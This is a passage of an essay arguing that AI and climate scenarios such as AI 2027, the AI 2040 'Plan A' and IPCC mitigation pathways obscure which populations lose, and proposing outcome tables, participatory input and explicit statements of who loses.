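| Oversight Committee (10 to 20 people) | Controls the AI systems | Ranks above the richest investors | Keeps control or gives it up |
| People with the right AI investments | OpenBrain reaches $10 trillion | Many become billionaires | Unknown |
| Other Americans | Job losses, then a well-managed transition | Basic income, but a widening wealth gap | Unknown |
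| People in China | Relief at a treaty whose real terms they don't know | Unknown | A bloodless coup, then elections |
| Europeans | No competitive AI of their own | Unknown | World government under US control |
| Africa, the Middle East and South America | Less influence; incomes unknown | No poverty in developing countries | World government under US control |
| South and South-East Asia | Unknown | No poverty in developing countries | World government under US control |
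| Animals | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| AI systems, if they have welfare | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

Eleven of the 27 cells are completely unknown. The row for Africa, the Middle East and South America still shows that poor people there become much richer while their countries lose influence. A summary that mentioned only the end of poverty, or only American control, would hide one of these changes.

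The table also shows a gap in the plot. OpenBrain expects to make a million robots a month by the middle of 2028, and poverty ends in 2029, but the story leaves open what happens to a garment worker in Dhaka in between. She might lose her job, or she might find a better one, because factories around the world run day and night that summer and recruit new workers.

The AI Futures Project wanted to forecast a race between two countries, so it would be unfair to treat every blank in its scenario as a mistake. It also discloses more inequality than most company visions do. The next writer can start by filling in the blanks.

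### When the story becomes a recommendation

The same group, the AI Futures Project, published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, in July 2026. In it, the United States and China agree in 2029 to avoid a reckless race. They make AI research public, let dozens of companies catch up, and delay superintelligence until 2040. The group calls this "Plan A" and wants governments to try something like it. That makes the missing rows more important, since anyone who recommends a future should be able to tell the people in it what they would get.

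In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who wrote some of the text, says other countries become "sort-of-but-not-really-voting observers" who follow the rules in exchange for data centres, access to the AI systems and a share of the wealth. He calls this a nice gesture that isn't strictly necessary, because no other country could do much with AI anyway. A share under an agreement is more secure than the foreign aid in *AI 2027*, but a country with no real vote would struggle to enforce it.

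The figures are also more detailed for some people than for others. Only 8 per cent of Americans still do paid work under Plan A, according to Rodriguez and Cox's introduction to an interview with Kokotajlo. A "citizen's dividend" replaces their wages, and the Astral Codex Ten post puts it at $25,000 a person in 2033 and $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. For observer countries, the post mentions only "a share", without an amount, so a reader in Kenya can't tell whether it means ten dollars or a million.

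A scenario's end date also affects which losses show. The team moved the question of who gets which galaxies into an epilogue and a supplement, because it worried that policymakers in Washington would find the subject too odd. A LessWrong post, *Contra the AI 2040 Epilogue on Permanent Inequality*, objects that people in the epilogue receive claims to resources in space and may sell them, so those who were rich when advanced AI arrived can buy up other people's galaxies and keep them for ever. The post compares this to Russia in the 1990s, where ordinary people received shares in state companies and largely sold them cheaply.

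The critic argues that years of life are at stake, since someone with a thousand times the energy could live roughly a thousand times as long. The proposed remedies are to ban the sale of these claims, or to leave most of space unallocated so that later generations can share it out. The critic admits that a ban would block some trades that both sides want.

By the definitions used so far, this is a smaller gain rather than an absolute loss. Even the owner of a single galaxy would be extremely rich by today's standards, and the critic ranks Plan A's future among the best 5 per cent of plausible ones. But a reader who stopped at 2040 would have no reason to suspect that the gap might become permanent.

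### Climate scenarios and the regions inside them

Climate researchers have worked on this problem for much longer. Their Shared Socioeconomic Pathways are five storylines about how societies could develop this century, each with projections of population, education and income. The storylines also describe inequality. In the fourth pathway, "Inequality", the gap widens between a well-educated, internationally connected elite and a large, poorly paid majority. The elite has the technology to cut emissions fairly easily, but poor people remain badly exposed to floods and droughts. Researchers rate each pathway separately on how hard it makes cutting emissions and how hard it makes adapting to a warmer climate. The fourth rates well on cutting emissions and badly on adapting, and a single combined score would have obscured that difference.

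Modellers then combine storylines like these with a temperature limit and calculate how the world could meet it. *Equity assessment of global mitigation pathways in the IPCC Sixth Assessment Report* (Kanitkar, Mythri and Jayaraman, 2024) examines 556 of the resulting scenarios, all assessed by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that reviews climate science. Each scenario divides the world into ten regions and limits warming to 1.5 or 2 degrees. In every scenario, today's global inequalities in income, energy use and emissions continue in 2050. Developed countries also burn more fossil fuel per person in 2050 than developing countries, and remove less carbon dioxide from the air. A global total hides these differences, just as mean income hid the poor region's loss in Outcome X.

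Some of the inequality comes from how the models work. They usually select the cheapest global path, and some use Negishi weights, which treat the existing distribution of income as optimal. In *Climate Justice and Equitable Futures*, Kanitkar and Jayaraman (2025) extend the criticism to food security and the risk of hunger, and consider whether scenarios could be both fair and compatible with climate goals.

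Modellers have a reasonable defence, which Pachauri, Pelz and colleagues set out in *Science*. The IPCC pathways show where investment would cut emissions most cheaply and are "agnostic about who should finance" it. A cheap solar farm in India may be good for the climate whether India or Germany pays for it. Pachauri and colleagues therefore keep the pathways' investment needs and work out each region's fair contribution separately.

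This approach handles the division of costs better than it handles differences in how people live. Even if Germany pays for the solar farm, Indians in the scenario still use far less energy than Germans in 2050. Payments large enough to make Indians richer would also increase their demand for energy, so the pathway itself would have to change. Some modellers now accept that scenarios should represent justice better, although no model will capture every aspect of it.

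The IPCC did caution that most of its pathways make no explicit assumptions about global equity. Jayaraman and Kanitkar, in *No Equity in the IPCC AR6 Global Modelled Scenarios*, call such cautions "weak qualifiers" that don't capture how unequal the regional outcomes are. They have a point. A general warning is useful when nobody knows who loses, but it is a poor substitute for regional results, and the models had already calculated those for ten regions.

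### Bringing other people into the story

In participatory foresight, people who would be affected by a future help write the scenario. In 1991 and 1992, 22 South Africans from rival political camps, business and universities met at Mont Fleur, near Cape Town, and wrote four stories about the country after apartheid. In one, "Icarus", a popular new government spends far more than it can afford and the economy crashes. People from the left helped write this story, which was meant as a warning to the left.

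AI scenarios have so far drawn heavily on experts. The AI Futures Project ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act out decisions, and collected comments from more than 100 people. It says its research and these exercises forced it to be much more concrete. The Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures*, a set of scenarios that follows Europe's experience, came from an in-house team and an independent group of AI experts. These participants can catch technical errors, but someone who had lost a call-centre job in Manila would be more likely to notice that a scenario leaves out how people like her would pay their rent.

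The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* surveyed 1,041 people in 64 countries about what they want from the wealth that AI creates. Some of the proposals it responded to were much narrower in scope, including an OpenAI idea for a fund that would give Americans an automatic stake in AI companies. Asking people in so many countries reopens the question of who should own such a fund. But survey respondents answer questions that somebody else chose, and they can't change what happens in a scenario.

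Scenario writers could also draw on work by researchers in poorer regions. In *Why Global South Countries Need to Care About Highly Capable AI*, Cecil Abungu of the ILINA Program in Kenya and colleagues expect highly capable AI to hit some countries disproportionately hard, such as those with weak state institutions or a dependence on labour-intensive work. They present this as an argument rather than a dated story. A scenario could start from the same weaknesses and follow one government as the country's factories lose orders.

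Participants also need some power over the result. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* (2026), written by a large group of experts, explains that people from industry could comment on drafts but had no vote or veto, and that the other contributors were free to ignore their comments. This rule is a sensible way to limit the influence of companies, but it would put a garment workers' union in about the same position as Kenya under Plan A. Authors could at least publish the changes that participants asked for and explain which ones they made.

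### One future, several narrators

Writers can also give each region its own storyline. Winter-Levy (2026), in *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*, presents four scenarios for middle powers, influential countries that lead neither side of the race. An overall success can look like a partial failure from the viewpoint of a region that loses out. *A Transformative AI Strategy for Europe* warns that even if AI turns out mostly well, the wealth and strategic leverage it creates will by default concentrate outside Europe.

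Europeans have think tanks to write separate storylines for them, but many of the people with the most to lose do not. Separate storylines can also contradict each other. One writer might have Viet Nam avoid losses by taking over Bangladesh's clothing exports, while another has Bangladesh avoid them by taking over Viet Nam's. Both stories look plausible until someone reads them together and sees that they conflict.

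A scenario can show losses by using several narrators for one future, because they all have to share the same events and dates. In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, one narrator could sit on the Oversight Committee while others live in Detroit, Shenzhen and Dhaka. The writer would then have to show whose taxes pay for any foreign aid that reaches Dhaka in 2029 and when it arrives, which would help explain what happens between the spread of robots and the end of poverty. The narrator in Shenzhen would know only the cover story about the treaty, so readers would see both what she loses and why she doesn't protest.

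The cheapest method is a required statement of who loses. For the slowdown ending, it might read:

> By 2030, most people outside the United States have less say over their own affairs than they did in 2025. People in China get no clear share of space. Workers who lose their jobs in 2028 come to depend on public payments. We have not worked out how people in South Asia live before aid arrives, or what happens to animals.

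The European strategy already has something close to the last sentence. Its list of important questions that it doesn't cover includes "the distribution of gains from AI". This is much better than silence, because nobody can mistake the omission for good news. But a list of omissions could easily become a routine disclaimer. To prevent that, the statement should name at least one population, its baseline, and the condition under which it loses.

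### Where more detail stops helping

Writers could easily fill in the unknown cells, but doing so would often be dishonest. The AI Futures Project thinks AI could plausibly improve up to about five times faster or slower during 2027 than in its story, so a figure for average income in Malawi in 2029 would be a guess based on another guess. Adding detail also makes a story less likely to be right as a whole. If each of the nine rows in the table had an independent 80 per cent chance of being correct, the chance that all nine were correct would be 13 per cent. Writers can reduce the problem by stating the direction of a change and its conditions instead of an amount ("poorer if clothing orders fall before aid arrives"), and by leaving a cell unknown when they have no basis for either.

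Participants may not represent the people they seem to speak for. The Collective Intelligence Project survey had 1,041 participants, or about 16 per country. That is enough to show that views differ around the world, but far too few to show what poor people in any one country want. Workshops have the same problem on a smaller scale, since an official from the capital may know little about a fishing village. They are still useful for finding losses missing from a scenario, because one person can point out an omission without representing anybody.

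Tables can also grow so large that nobody reads them. A table covering nine populations at three dates, with separate entries for income, health, work and political influence, would need 108 cells. One way to keep it short is to split a group only when some members are likely to gain while others lose. Garment workers and software exporters in Bangladesh probably need separate rows, but garment workers in two neighbouring towns can probably share one.

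The most serious doubt is whether better scenarios change what anyone does. Rodriguez and Cox report that millions of people have read *AI 2027*, including the American vice-president, JD Vance. This shows that a scenario can reach powerful people, but not that it changed a policy, let alone that adding a row for South Asia would have changed one. Trevor Manuel took part at Mont Fleur and later restrained spending as South Africa's finance minister, which is consistent with the lesson of the "Icarus" scenario, but he had many other reasons to do so.

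Describing a loss could backfire. The critic of the *AI 2040* epilogue fears that policymakers will more readily accept a permanent underclass if influential authors describe it as tolerable. Because of this risk, a scenario should keep its description of a loss separate from any verdict on it. Leaving the loss out would be harder to justify, since the people affected can't object to something they haven't heard about.

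More scenarios would at least make comparison possible. *Plan A* (Larsen, 2026) points out that nobody has publicly worked through the rival proposals for handling advanced AI in nearly as much detail, and calls for a large set of competing scenarios. If these scenarios covered the same populations and dates, readers could see whether a loss occurs under one plan or under all of them. Researchers could also test whether stating who loses affects decisions, by giving officials the same scenario with or without that statement and comparing the policies they choose. Choices are easier in an experiment than in a cabinet, so an effect might not carry over to government. But if the statement made no difference even in the experiment, it would be hard to defend as more than a courtesy.
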